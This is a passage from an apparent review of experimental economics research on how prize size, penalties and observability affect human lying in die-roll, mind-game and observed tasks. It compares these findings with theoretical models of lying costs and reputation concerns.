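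Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, also found less lying at the highest of three payoff levels, though in an observed task. They mention a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where Cohn and colleagues (2019) found that people were more likely to return a lost wallet when it contained more money.

The wallet result is striking because a person who keeps the wallet gains more when it holds more cash. But the owner also loses more, and Gerlach and colleagues found that a larger loss for the other person discouraged lying in sender-receiver games. Keeping a wallet also doesn't require a false statement. The wallets are therefore better evidence about concern for other people than about how the size of the payoff affects lying.

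### Opposite responses behind a flat average

The average amount of lying can stay the same as the payoff rises, even if many individuals change their behaviour. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) found signs of this, according to Le Maux and colleagues. Some participants didn't respond to the payoff, some lied more as it rose, and some lied less. Rahwan and colleagues report that lying in the same study barely increased overall, even though the stakes reached 110 dollars.

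The responses can cancel out. Suppose 100 people would all earn more by lying, and 30 of them lie for a prize of 1 dollar. When the prize is 50 dollars, 15 of those 30 tell the truth, while 15 of the other 70 lie. The lying rate is still 30 percent, but almost a third of the people have changed their behaviour.

Most of the experiments described so far could not detect this, because each person saw only one prize. Examining the full range of reports may not help either, because the reports will look identical at both prizes if the new liars make the same false claims as the ones who stopped. Researchers have to observe the same people at several prize levels, with enough rounds at each to distinguish lying from luck. But participants who see the prize change may guess the purpose of the study and adjust their behaviour.

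Some people might lie more for a larger prize because they have more to gain. Others might lie less because the amount draws their attention to the moral side of the choice, a possibility that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi raised when they designed their high-stakes treatment. They may see claiming an extra 10 cents as a harmless exaggeration but an extra 50 dollars as theft. People with an income target, as in Balasubramanian and colleagues' explanation, could also stop lying once honest reporting pays enough.

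These differences affect how far the average result applies. If nobody responds to the prize, the average should also be flat in a new group, but if it is flat because two groups cancel each other out, it depends on how many people of each kind take part. For example, a well-paid opportunity to cheat might mainly attract people who lie more when the prize is larger. Lying would then rise with the stakes among those who took it, even if it stayed flat in a random sample.

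### Penalties have a clearer effect

People respond much more consistently to punishment than to payoff size. Thielmann and Hilbig (2018) used a die-roll task to study how the chance of being caught and the severity of the sanction affect lying. According to von Loessl and colleagues' summary, willingness to lie fell strongly when either one increased, which is what Becker's model predicts.

Suppose a lie gains 5 dollars, and someone caught lying loses the 5 dollars and pays a fine of 15. On average, the lie gains 3 dollars if the chance of being caught is one in ten, and loses 5 dollars if the chance is one in two. A person who cares only about the average payoff will lie as long as the chance of being caught is below one in four. Raising the fine lowers that threshold, and raising the gain from lying increases it.

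Becker's model therefore predicts a response to both prizes and penalties when detection is possible, but no response to the prize in experiments without penalties. Raising the prize and adding a penalty affect different people, so the weak response to prizes and the strong response to penalties are less contradictory than they appear. A penalty can deter people who would otherwise lie for money, and they have already shown that money influences them. A larger prize increases lying only if it sways people who turned down a smaller one even though they faced no risk of punishment.

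This difference also limits what the evidence shows about whether rewards or punishments affect lying more. A fair comparison would start from the same conditions and raise the prize for some participants and the expected fine for others by the same amount. It would also have to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of being exposed as a liar. Experimenters have to discover a lie before they can fine someone for it, so a participant who faces a higher detection probability risks exposure as well as losing money. Some of the fall in lying may come from wanting to avoid exposure, which would matter even if the fine were zero.

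## Experiments that change who can see the lie

People may dislike others knowing that they lied, even when they risk no fine. Experimenters can strengthen that worry by recording the draw, or ease it by hiding the participant's identity or using a task that cannot be recorded. These changes may affect both how much people lie and how lying varies with the size of the prize. Only the second effect is relevant to Kajackaite and Gneezy's claim that fear of exposure hides the effect of larger stakes.

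An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 30 percent of people lie in a private die roll, whether the prize is 1 dollar or 10. When a computer records the roll, 15 percent lie at each prize. Recording has halved the amount of lying, but the stake response is zero with or without it. Now suppose that in a mind game 40 percent lie for 1 dollar and 55 percent lie for 10. Here the stake response is 15 points. To measure how much the extra privacy changed it, researchers need a low-prize group and a high-prize group in each task, and they compare the two increases. If *L* is the lying rate, the quantity of interest is

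$$D = (L^{mind}_{high} - L^{mind}_{low}) - (L^{die}_{high} - L^{die}_{low}).$$

In the example, *D* is 15 points. An experiment can't measure *D* if it offers only one prize, however many levels of privacy it compares, or if it varies the prize in only one task.

### Recording the draw reduces lying

In an experiment by Abeler and colleagues, 155 people drew a number that nobody else could see, and 133 people drew one on a computer that recorded it. Both groups paid themselves anonymously from an envelope of coins. People reported much lower numbers when the computer recorded the draw.

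Embarrassment in front of a particular person can't easily explain this, because nobody could identify the liars. Perhaps some participants didn't trust the procedure and thought the researchers could identify them. Or perhaps people dislike a lie of theirs being visible, even anonymously. Distrust could easily grow with the payoff, whereas discomfort about a visible lie might not depend on the amount at all.

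In the study by Fries and colleagues, people cheated less when the experimenter could see more of the draw, but making the reports more anonymous didn't change the average report. This agrees with Abeler and colleagues' result. If anonymity makes little difference on average, the named and double-anonymous versions of the Zurich die roll in older studies can be treated as similar, but a task that records the roll is different. Some people could still have lied more under anonymity while others lied less, leaving the average unchanged.

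Visibility also affects which lies people tell. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) found that the most common lie was to claim the highest number, but some liars claimed a lower one. More people told these partial lies when the experimenter couldn't see the draw. Suppose someone draws a two and the best-paid number is ten. If the experimenter can't see the draw, claiming an eight is less suspicious than claiming a ten, because people expect liars to choose ten. If the experimenter can see it, an eight is just as obviously false as a ten and pays less.

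Partial lying also increased when the highest number was less likely to come up. That fits the same explanation, since claiming a rare result attracts more suspicion. It suggests that people in private-draw tasks care what others will infer from their report, even though nobody can check it. Recording the draw can therefore change both how many people lie and how much they lie, and the average report combines these two effects.

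*Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* compares an observed online task, in which the draw appeared on the participant's screen, with an online mind game. Observation had a particularly strong effect on lying, and Parra concluded that observed online tasks are therefore more likely to show no significant difference between treatments. If almost everyone is honest because the computer records the true draw, there is little lying for a change in the instructions or the prize to affect.

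This floor effect can look like a difference in how people respond to stakes. Suppose a larger prize multiplies the odds of lying by 1.5 in both the observed task and the mind game. If 5 percent of people lie for the smaller prize in the observed task, about 7 percent will lie for the larger one. If 40 percent lie for the smaller prize in the mind game, 50 percent will lie for the larger one. Lying rises by about 2 percentage points in the observed task and 10 in the mind game, even though the odds changed by the same factor. A researcher who finds a larger response in a mind game should therefore check whether the difference remains when the responses are measured as proportional changes in the odds.

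In these experiments, people lied less when the experimenter could see the draw, but the experiments are not fully independent because some share researchers. Gneezy and Kajackaite worked on both the 2018 study and the one by Fries and colleagues. Parra, who ran the online comparison, also worked on the Fries study. Abeler and colleagues are a separate team and reached the same conclusion with a different payment procedure, which makes the finding more reliable.

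Many people stay honest even when no evidence could expose a lie, so fear of exposure explains only some of their honesty. *The impact of lying aversion and prosociality on cheating* used a mind game with five colours, in which one person in five would match by chance. In two of its treatments, the first player could earn more for both members of a pair by claiming a match. More than half of the people didn't lie, even though lying would have helped someone else and no record could have contradicted them.

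### Raising the prize when no record can exist

Kajackaite and Gneezy varied the prize in an ordinary private-draw task and in a mind game. In the ordinary task, a larger prize didn't lead to more lying. In the mind game, people lied more overall, and lying clearly increased with the prize. Le Maux and colleagues summarize the result by saying that dishonesty increases with the payoff once people no longer worry about exposure.

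Kajackaite and Gneezy argue that people weigh the gain from a lie against what deters them from telling it, including a fear of exposure that grows with the prize. In a private die roll, that fear can offset the temptation of a larger prize. A mind game removes the fear, so false reports should become more common as the prize grows.

A larger prize could increase both the chance of exposure and the shame that exposure would bring. Someone might feel worse if others found out about a lie for 50 dollars than about a lie for 50 cents, even if discovery were equally likely. A mind game removes both worries because no one can prove a lie, so its results can't separate their effects. In an observed task, the experimenter always knows whether someone lied, so the chance of discovery is the same for every prize and can't explain why lying changes with the stakes, if it does.

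Later papers cite different findings from the study. *Is Dishonesty Persistent?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2019) cites the absence of a strong incentive effect in tasks without another player, while Le Maux and colleagues cite the increase in lying at higher stakes when exposure is impossible. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who sees only one could conclude that Kajackaite and Gneezy had shown that stakes matter or that they don't.

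A clear response in one task and none in the other is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the larger prize raised lying by 15 points in a mind game and by 6 points in a die roll, each with a standard error of 5 points. Only the first increase would be statistically significant, but the 9-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Evidence for the claim has to come from *D* itself, which is harder to estimate than either response alone.

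Researchers have since tested stakes in other mind games. In *How Absolute and Relative Payoffs Shape Dishonesty*, Necker and Le Maux (2026) separately varied two amounts that most experiments change together: the payment for reporting no success, and the extra amount paid for reporting success. A larger extra amount led to more lying, while a higher payment for reporting no success led to less.

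Le Maux and Necker (2020), in *The relative and absolute gain of dishonesty*, registered what appears to be the same experiment. They planned to recruit 1,080 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and assign 120 to each of nine payment schemes. In each of ten rounds, a participant guessed which of six letters a wheel of fortune would show, then reported whether the guess was right. The table shows what each scheme would pay for a claimed match and the percentage by which that exceeds the payment for a miss.

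| Payment for a miss | Gap of 5 cents | Gap of 15 cents | Gap of 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 10 cents (+100%) | 20 cents (+300%) | 30 cents (+500%) |
| 15 cents | 20 cents (+33%) | 30 cents (+100%) | 40 cents (+167%) |
| 25 cents | 30 cents (+20%) | 40 cents (+60%) | 50 cents (+100%) |

Moving from left to right raises the stakes without changing the payment for honestly reporting a miss. This fits the definition of a stake response better than the usual method of multiplying every payoff, and in Necker and Le Maux's results it increases lying. Moving down a column raises that payment while keeping the stakes the same, which reduces lying.

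The diagonal from the top left to the bottom right corresponds to the usual method, which multiplies both payments by three and then by five. The gap and the level rise together, so their effects work against each other. Le Maux and Necker suggest in their registration that this is one reason so many experiments find no effect of stakes. For example, when Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the Zurich payoffs, a student who rolled a three could gain six francs instead of two by claiming a five, but would also earn nine francs instead of three for an honest report.

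Necker and Le Maux found that dishonesty fell most when they moved from the highest relative gain to the lowest. If the final experiment used the registered payments, those are the 500 percent scheme in the top right corner and the 20 percent scheme in the bottom left. Both pay 30 cents for a claimed match, so how much people lied depended heavily on what they would have earned by admitting a miss.

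The reason the level matters is less clear. Someone with 25 cents is hardly richer than someone with 5, so the common economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more probably doesn't explain it. People may instead judge the gain in proportion to the honest payment, so that an extra 5 cents seems larger when that payment is 5 cents than when it is 25. They may also feel less entitled to cheat an experimenter who already pays them well.

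Necker and Le Maux's result supports only half of Kajackaite and Gneezy's. Lying did respond to the stakes in a mind game, but the registered design has no comparison task with a visible or recordable draw, so it can't test the other half. The result also offers a rival explanation for flat responses in ordinary tasks that doesn't depend on fear of exposure. But if a private draw and a mind game use the same payments, the payment level rises equally in both, so this explanation can't account for lying that responds to the prize in one and not the other.

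The sums were also small. An honest participant would match about 1.7 times in ten rounds, so someone who always claimed a match would gain about 8.3 times the gap. That is roughly 42 cents over the whole experiment with the smallest gap and 2.08 dollars with the largest, on top of a one-dollar participation fee. How people responded within that range doesn't show how they would respond to gains between 2 and 50 dollars.

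*High stakes*, the experiment with the widest range of prizes, was also a mind game. A 500-fold increase in the prize raised the standardized report by only about 0.06. Kajackaite and Gneezy's account implies a clear increase in lying, so the direction fits, but the size is closer to the flat results from ordinary die rolls.

The lottery in *High stakes* could have weakened the response in two ways. It reduced the prize's expected value, and an honest person also had a reasonable chance of qualifying for it, so the honest payoff grew along with the gain from lying. The higher honest payoff would have limited the increase in lying if the level effect that Necker and Le Maux found also holds at larger amounts.

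Repetition may also matter, because it brings back some of the suspicion that a mind game is supposed to remove. In a single round with a six-letter wheel, an honest person would report a match one time in six. Over ten rounds, an honest person would report five or more matches only about 1.5 percent of the time, and ten matches in about one series out of 60 million. A series of claims can therefore be almost impossible to believe even though no record can contradict any one of them. The ten coin flips in *High stakes* give weaker evidence of lying.

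Participants on Mechanical Turk had another reason to avoid suspicion. Le Maux and Necker admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent, meaning that past employers had accepted nearly all their work. Some workers may have feared that an implausible score would lead to a rejection. If so, even a mind game carries some risk of exposure, and a one-shot version with anonymous payment would better test what people do when there is no such risk.

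### Raising the prize when the experimenter knows the truth

If fear of exposure limits lying at high stakes, the effect should be clearest in tasks where researchers can observe the lie. Le Maux and colleagues ran such a task with 560 people at the University of Rennes. In each of 20 rounds, six boxes on a screen hid the numbers one to six in random order. Participants opened the boxes and reported the number in the first one they had clicked. The computer recorded that click, so the researchers could identify every false report.

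The lowest payoffs ran from 10 cents for a one to 60 cents for a six. Payoffs were ten times as high for a second group, from 1 to 6 euros, and 40 times as high for a third, from 4 to 24 euros. Someone whose first box held a one could gain 50 cents, 5 euros or 20 euros by reporting a six. Participants took home 19.94 euros on average, too little for every round to have been paid, so a lie in a given round was worth less on average than these amounts.

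Some participants also learned after each round what percentage of the other four people in their group had reported truthfully. The table shows the share of decisions in which people overstated their number, and how many people never did.

| Payoff range | Overstated, no information about others | Overstated, with information | People who never overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 to €0.60 | 32.5% | 33.6% | 35.6% |
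| €1 to €6 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| €4 to €24 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 48.1% |

Multiplying the payoffs by ten made no clear difference, but multiplying them by 40 reduced lying by more than 10 points. Lying fell both because more people stayed honest throughout and because those who lied only some of the time did so less often, in 35 percent of their chances instead of 44 percent. When participants had no information about others, the difference in lying between the smallest and largest payoffs was about as large in the last five rounds as in the first five, so the fall wasn't just caution in an unfamiliar task. The version that Le Maux and colleagues published in 2024 also reports the fall.

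The experiment produced 11,200 decisions, but they came from 560 people, many of whom influenced one another through the group information. Le Maux and colleagues allowed for this in a regression and estimated the fall at 10.5 points, with a standard error of 4.2. The 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 19 points, so lying probably fell, but by an uncertain amount. For the tenfold increase, the interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 11.

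The computer recorded every click, so the experimenter was equally likely to know about a lie at every payoff. Concern about exposure could therefore explain the fall in lying only if people mind exposure more when they have lied for more money. Le Maux and colleagues list this among several possible explanations. Lying for a larger amount may also feel worse in itself, participants may have been reluctant to cost the experimenter so much, or generous payments may have made them grateful. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

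Le Maux and colleagues tried to rule out the higher honest payoff as the cause. If people compare sums of money, the difference in lying between those who see a one and those who see a five should widen when each step is worth 4 euros instead of 10 cents. The gap was 29.5 points at the lowest payoffs, 35 at the middle ones and 28.4 at the highest. They concluded that people respond more to how far their number is from six than to how many euros that distance is worth, and that reluctance to lie must have risen with the payoffs.

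That conclusion depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. People lied less at the highest payoffs, so a gap of 28.4 points was about 1.3 times the overall lying rate there, compared with about 0.9 times at the lowest payoffs. Relative to the overall lying rate, the true number mattered more when the stakes were higher. Two of the same researchers later found that a higher payoff level reduces lying in a mind game, which is another reason to keep the higher honest payoff as a possible explanation.

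Telling participants what share of the group had been honest indirectly tests whether reminding people that they are observed affects lying. The computer had to compare each person's click with their report to calculate that share, so the feedback reminded participants every round that the computer had a record of who had lied. Lying was no lower with the feedback than without it. Learning how many others lied may have encouraged people to lie and offset the reminder, so the comparison doesn't isolate either effect, but it provides no evidence that drawing attention to the record makes people more honest.

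All of Le Maux and colleagues' participants played the observed task, so the experiment shows how lying changed with the payoff when the experimenter could see it, but not whether observation caused the pattern. Balasubramanian and colleagues couldn't observe their participants' coin flips and still found that lying declined at the highest payments, so such a decline can occur without observation.

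Lying can also increase sharply with the stakes when the experimenter can see the lie. In Belot and van de Ven's first experiment, 138 students in Amsterdam played buyers and sellers. Each seller drew a green card for a good product or a red one for a bad product, then told the buyer face to face that the product was good or bad and talked for 90 seconds. The buyer guessed the card's colour and never learned the truth, but the experimenter knew which card the seller had drawn.

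A buyer earned 20 euros for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With low incentives, the seller earned 18 euros if the buyer guessed green and 12 if the buyer guessed red. With high incentives, the seller earned 30 euros for a guess of green and nothing for a guess of red. Sellers with a red card lied 38 percent of the time when incentives were low and 71 percent when they were high.

Each seller faced both high and low incentives, half starting with the high ones and half with the low ones, and the order made a large difference. Lying fell from 87 to 27 percent among sellers who started high, but rose only from 48 to 54 percent among those who started low. The simplest comparison is between the two groups in the first half of the experiment, when 87 percent lied with high incentives and 48 percent with low ones, because earlier incentives couldn't have influenced anyone yet.

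Belot and van de Ven repeated the game with 188 people who saw photographs of each other while exchanging chat messages. They added a group that faced low incentives throughout, and lying in that group declined over time. This decline explains part of the asymmetry, since it adds to the fall in lying when incentives drop and offsets the rise when they increase. After allowing for the trend, Belot and van de Ven still found that sellers responded strongly to the stakes.

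Experiments usually raise incentives by multiplying the payments. This game instead widened the gap between the payments from 6 to 30 euros and cut the lower one from 12 euros to zero. Necker and Le Maux's results suggest that both changes should increase lying. The buyer's possible loss stayed at 20 euros, so sellers could gain more by lying without doing the buyer more harm. Exaggeration may also seem more normal in a sales conversation than when reporting a number.

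These differences make it hard to compare the Amsterdam sellers directly with the participants in Rennes. But the sellers' behavior shows that observation alone doesn't make people insensitive to stakes. They lied far more when they had more to gain, even though the person they lied to sat in front of them and the experimenter could check every card.

### How much evidence there is for the interaction

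Kajackaite and Gneezy varied both the prize and the possibility of exposure, which is necessary to measure *D*. Later experiments each varied only one. Le Maux and colleagues varied the payoff in an observed task, and Necker and Le Maux varied it in a mind game. Fries and colleagues varied visibility, as did Parra in the online comparison. These experiments make parts of the original result more believable, but they don't repeat its central comparison.

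The trial that Gneezy and colleagues registered in 2026 won't repeat it either, because it has no group with a recorded draw or a mind game. Adding the missing comparison would take many more people. *D* combines four groups, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a simple difference between two. Groups of 250 could detect a simple difference of about 12 points, but *D* would have to be at least about 17 points to be detected. Detecting a *D* of 12 points would take about 500 people in each of the four groups.

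Researchers could run an easier but weaker test by using Abeler and colleagues' pooled data to estimate a separate stake effect for mind games. They would need to repeat the estimate without Kajackaite and Gneezy's own treatments to see whether the same pattern appears in the other studies.

The table shows how lying responds to payoff size in each type of task except sender-receiver games, where concern for the other player also affects the response.

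| Task | What happened to lying as payoffs rose | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Observed task | Little change at first, then a fall at the highest payoffs | At least one: Le Maux and colleagues |
| Private draw | No clear change in three studies, a rise and then a fall in one | At least four: Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi; Kajackaite and Gneezy; Balasubramanian and colleagues; *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* |
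| Mind game | A clear rise in one study, a small rise in another, and in a third a rise with the gap but a fall with the level | At least three: Kajackaite and Gneezy; *High stakes*; Necker and Le Maux |

Kajackaite and Gneezy's study appears in two rows, so the table contains seven separate studies. Le Maux and Necker worked on both the observed task and one of the mind games, so those two rows are slightly less independent. The studies also differ in participants, payments and number of rounds, any of which could produce differences between rows. Results in the mind-game row lean towards more lying at higher stakes, but the largest experiment there found only a small increase. The evidence linking the increase to having no risk of exposure still comes mainly from Kajackaite and Gneezy.

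## Theories of why a bigger prize buys so few extra lies

In the simplest theory of lying, each person has a fixed lying cost, so the share of people who lie for a gain of *s* is *F*(*s*), the share whose cost is below *s*. That share can't fall as the prize grows, and it stays level only if nobody's cost is between the smaller prize and the larger one.

The theory could therefore fit flat data if everyone would either lie for almost nothing or refuse any prize an experimenter could afford, but many people seem to be in between. In the observed task that Le Maux and colleagues ran at Rennes, people who saw a one and could gain 50 cents lied 29.5 percentage points more often than people who saw a five and could gain 10 cents. If lying costs are fixed sums of money, nearly three people in ten must have a cost between 10 and 50 cents.

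With payoffs ten times as high, someone who sees a five can gain 1 euro by lying, which is more than any of those costs. People who saw a five should then have lied at least as often as people who saw a one had lied for 50 cents. Overall lying should have risen sharply, but it hardly changed. Participants responded to a 40-cent difference in what they could gain within one payoff scale, but hardly responded when every payoff was multiplied by ten.

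A fixed cost of lying can't explain partial lies either, where people overstate their result but claim less than the maximum. *Disguising Lies* (Khalmetski and Sliwka, 2017) points out that someone who bears the same cost for any lie might as well claim the maximum. A cost that rises steeply with the size of the lie can produce partial lies, but Abeler and colleagues found two patterns that no conventional model with only a lying cost can explain. People were more likely to lie by reporting a high number when that number was more likely to come up, and their reports changed when the experimenter could see the draw. Both patterns suggest that people care what others will infer from their reports.

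### Adding a reputation cost

Abeler and colleagues formalized a wide range of explanations and ran new experiments to distinguish between them. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Their fitted model has one term for each motive:

$$u = r - c\,L - \theta\,\Lambda(r)$$

Here *r* is the payoff from the report, and *L* is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. Λ(*r*) is the share of liars among everyone who makes that report, and θ measures how much a person minds belonging to a group suspected of lying. The lying cost *c* is 3 for everyone, and θ is spread evenly between 0 and 12. Honest people bear the reputation cost too, because an observer can't tell a real six from a false one.

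Suppose that 37 percent of reported sixes and 15 percent of reported fives are lies, and that nobody lies to claim a one. Someone who rolls a one gets a utility of 1 from telling the truth. If their θ is 2, claiming a six is worth 6 − 3 − (2 × 0.37), or about 2.3, so they claim a six. If their θ is 5.5, a six is worth about 0.96 and a five about 1.2, so they claim a five. If their θ is 10, both lies are worth less than 1, so the person tells the truth. In this model, differences in θ alone produce full liars, partial liars and honest people.

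The shares of 37 and 15 percent are the equilibrium, meaning that when everyone responds to them as the model predicts, the resulting lies produce the same shares. The table shows the reports the model predicts from the fitted values. The last column keeps both costs the same but triples the payoffs, so a one pays 3 and a six pays 18.

| Number reported | Honest reporting | Fitted model | Fitted model, payoffs tripled |
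|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 19.6% | 25.8% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 26.6% | 58.3% |
| Standardized report | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

At the original payoffs, the model almost exactly reproduces the pooled average of 0.234. As in the data, some people still report the lowest number, and the top two numbers each come up more often than chance would produce. The model predicts less lying than occurred among the Zurich students, who lied more than the average group.

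### Tripling the payoffs

The calculations with tripled payoffs, which are not from Abeler and colleagues, keep the fitted values and change only the prize. They are easiest to follow when the experimenter sees the draw, because a lie is then certain to be recognized. The share of liars in the formula is therefore 1 for anyone who lies and 0 for anyone who doesn't. A person who rolled a one gains 5 by claiming a six but has a lying cost of 3, so they lie if θ is below 2. Since θ is spread evenly from 0 to 12, one in six of the people who rolled a one will lie.

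If the payoffs triple and the costs stay fixed, the same lie gains 15. Subtracting 3 leaves 12, and no one's θ is higher than that, so everyone who rolled a one lies. Three-quarters of those who rolled a two also lie, as do half of those who rolled a three and a quarter of those who rolled a four. Across all rolls, the share of people who lie rises tenfold, from 4 to 42 percent.

When the draw is private, the share rises from 13 to 52 percent and the standardized report from 0.23 to 0.75. No experiment with a comparable increase in payoffs has found increases nearly this large. In Zurich, the 95 percent interval for the effect of tripling payoffs had an upper limit of 0.12. In Rennes, where the experimenter saw the draw, even a tenfold increase in payoffs raised lying by at most 11 points.

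The failure doesn't depend on the numbers Abeler and colleagues chose. Khalmetski and Sliwka's main model is similar, except that people differ in their lying cost and share one reputation cost. They fitted it directly to the Zurich baseline, where it predicts that 36 percent of students claim five francs and 23 percent claim four. The actual figures were 35 and 27 percent. Without the reputation cost, the average squared error was more than four times as large.

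Tripling the payoffs in this model, with its fitted costs unchanged, raises the standardized report from 0.40 to 0.89, with nearly four in five students claiming the maximum. The model also predicts that students would stop lying to claim the second-highest payoff, because the extra money from claiming the highest would outweigh the suspicion it attracts. But 28 percent of the Zurich students with tripled payoffs reported the second-highest payoff, compared with 18 percent of their comparison group. A difference that size could be due to chance.

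Khalmetski and Sliwka prove that larger stakes must increase lying in their main model, whatever the sizes of the lying cost and the reputation cost. Multiplying the prize by *s* has the same effect as dividing both costs by *s*, and people lie more when these costs are lower. By the same reasoning, people should behave exactly as before if both costs grow in proportion to the prize, because the changes cancel out.

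The fitted model of Abeler and colleagues already contains an implicit assumption of this kind. Its lying cost is 3 points on a die, which is worth 60 cents in a study that pays 20 cents a point and 9 dollars in one that pays 3 dollars a point. If one set of values describes both studies, the cost in dollars must be 15 times as large in the second.

Lying can stay nearly flat even if costs grow slightly more slowly than the prize. Suppose costs are proportional to the prize raised to the power of 0.9. When the prize rises 500-fold, as in *High stakes*, costs rise about 270-fold, so the prize becomes only 1.9 times as large relative to them. Lying should then change about as much as it would if costs were fixed and the prize slightly less than doubled.

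Lying could also stay flat as the prize grows, even if people's aversion to lying is fixed, if they judge a payment by its ratio to the honest one, as Necker and Le Maux's results suggest they may. Moving from 1 euro to 6 would then be the same improvement as moving from 10 cents to 60. This explanation works less well when the honest payment is zero, because any gain is then infinitely large as a ratio.

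### Fear of exposure that grows with the prize

Kajackaite and Gneezy combine a fixed lying cost with a fear of exposure that rises with the prize. Le Maux and colleagues express the idea in a formula. Suppose an honest report pays *m*, a lie pays *n*, and the experimenter multiplies both by *x*. Leaving out their term for what people believe others are doing, a person who values every euro equally lies if

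$$x(n - m) > k + V(xn),$$

where *k* is a fixed moral cost and *V* is a worry about reputation that grows with the amount claimed.

A larger prize increases both the gain from lying and the worry about it, so lying can rise or fall. Suppose each extra euro claimed adds *v* euros of worry. For someone who saw the number *m* and could claim *n*, a larger prize then makes lying more attractive if *v* is below (*n* − *m*)/*n* and less attractive if *v* is above it. For someone who saw a one and could claim a six, the limit is 5/6, or about 83 cents of worry per euro claimed. For someone who saw a five, it is 1/6, or about 17 cents, because they must claim a large sum to gain a small one. If *v* is 50 cents, larger prizes should therefore encourage people who saw low numbers to lie and discourage people who saw high ones.

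The Rennes results give this version little support. Under it, the difference in lying between people who saw a one and people who saw a five should have kept widening as the payoffs rose, but it widened slightly and then narrowed. If each extra euro adds more worry than the last, lying first rises with the prize and then falls. That fits the decline at the highest payoffs in Rennes and the similar rise and fall that Balasubramanian and colleagues found.

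In a mind game, *V* drops out, so lying should rise with the prize, as Kajackaite and Gneezy found. This is the main advantage of their theory, since most rival theories predict the same response to stakes in a mind game as in a private die roll. In the model of Abeler and colleagues, for example, the reputation cost depends on the share of liars among people who give the same report. A reported match in a six-colour mind game is therefore as suspicious as a reported six on a die, even though a hidden camera could expose only the false six.

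Khalmetski and Sliwka's model of observed tasks distinguishes being suspected of lying from being caught. The experimenter checks the draw with probability γ. A liar who is checked bears the full reputation cost η, while anyone who isn't checked bears η times the probability, judged from the report alone, that they lied. Checking therefore works partly like a higher lying cost. It also gives liars less reason to avoid suspicion by reporting lower numbers.

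They tested this on the experiments of Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, in which participants reported a number from one to ten. The experimenter could see the draw in one task but not in the other, and they fitted the model to each task as if nobody checked the draws. If checking works as they suppose, the fitted lying cost should be higher in the observed task and the fitted reputation cost lower. As predicted, the scale of lying costs was 10.18 in the observed task and 4.98 in the private one, while the reputation cost was 2.45 in the observed task and 3.18 in the private one. In the fitted model, liars claim eight, nine or ten when the draw is private, but only nine or ten when it is observed.

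The same formula limits how much of the gain from lying fear of exposure can offset. In a private die roll, γ, the probability of exposure, should be close to zero, though it might rise with the prize if participants think a claim to a larger payoff is more likely to be investigated. Since γ can't exceed 1, this fear can offset at most η, which is 3.65 francs in the fit for the Zurich students. Tripling the payoffs raised the largest possible gain from 5 francs to 15, so even certain exposure would offset less than four of the ten extra francs. For fear of exposure to keep lying from increasing, the shame of being exposed must also grow with the prize.

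The stigma of lying doesn't have to grow with the prize. Fries (2023), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, models people who want to signal good moral character, and in that model some lies carry more stigma than others. A lie for a large sum could carry more stigma because it takes more from someone else. It could also carry less, because someone who lies for 10 cents reveals almost no scruples, while someone who lies for 50 dollars may have turned down many smaller temptations. If observers judge liars by the temptations they may have resisted, stigma shrinks as the prize grows, and lying should rise even faster than it would if stigma were fixed.

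Results from mind games also suggest that exposure is only part of the explanation. If the remaining cost of lying were fixed, lying should have risen far more than it did in *High stakes*. Necker and Le Maux added the same amount to the honest and dishonest payments, which left the gain from lying unchanged but increased the sum claimed. The term *V* predicts less lying in that case. They did find less, but in a mind game, where fear of exposure should have had no effect. Some cost that grows with the money seems to remain even when there can be no evidence of a lie.

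### Lying costs tied to the gain

That cost could be the lying cost itself. Khalmetski and Sliwka suggest this as an extension of their model, to explain why many studies find only weak effects of stakes. Each point of exaggeration gains *s* but also causes discomfort *a*(*s*), which grows with *s*. People weigh the net gain per point, *s* − *a*(*s*), against the fixed lying cost and the reputation cost. If the discomfort grows faster than the prize, the net gain shrinks and lying falls.

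In this version, lying stays level only if each extra franc of prize adds a franc of discomfort. Suppose a point is worth 1 franc and exaggerating by a point causes 40 centimes of discomfort, for a net gain of 60 centimes. If the experimenter then raises the value of a point to 3 francs and the discomfort rises in proportion, to 1.20 francs, the net gain also triples, and lying rises as much as it would in the original model. To hold the net gain at 60 centimes, the discomfort must rise to 2.40 francs, six times its original level.

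This is a demanding condition, and Khalmetski and Sliwka offer no independent evidence for it. It is needed because only one of the three costs grows with the prize. If the fixed lying cost and the reputation cost grew too, it would be enough for all three to grow in proportion to the prize.

The discomfort doesn't depend on anyone else, so it should work the same way in a mind game as in a die roll. The extension can therefore explain why a bigger prize had little effect on lying in *High stakes*, but not why prize size would affect lying only when nobody can prove a lie.

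### Protecting a self-image

In the article that introduced the matrix task, Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed that people weigh the money from cheating against their view of themselves as honest, a theory they called self-concept maintenance. In this theory, people cheat a little but stop before they would have to change that view. A larger prize makes each false claim more tempting, but it may also make the claim harder to excuse.

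This theory's prediction about stakes depends on how people measure their own dishonesty. If they allow themselves two or three false claims regardless of what each is worth, a bigger prize shouldn't change how much they lie. If they allow themselves to take a certain sum, they should make fewer false claims as each one becomes worth more.

*Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating* (Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, 2016) illustrates the second case with a calculation, although it doesn't present the calculation as a model of self-image. The discomfort is 2/9 of the square of the money taken, in dollars. The best lie adds two points at 1 dollar a point and one point at 2 dollars a point. The person takes 2 dollars either way, but their lying halves on the standardized scale.

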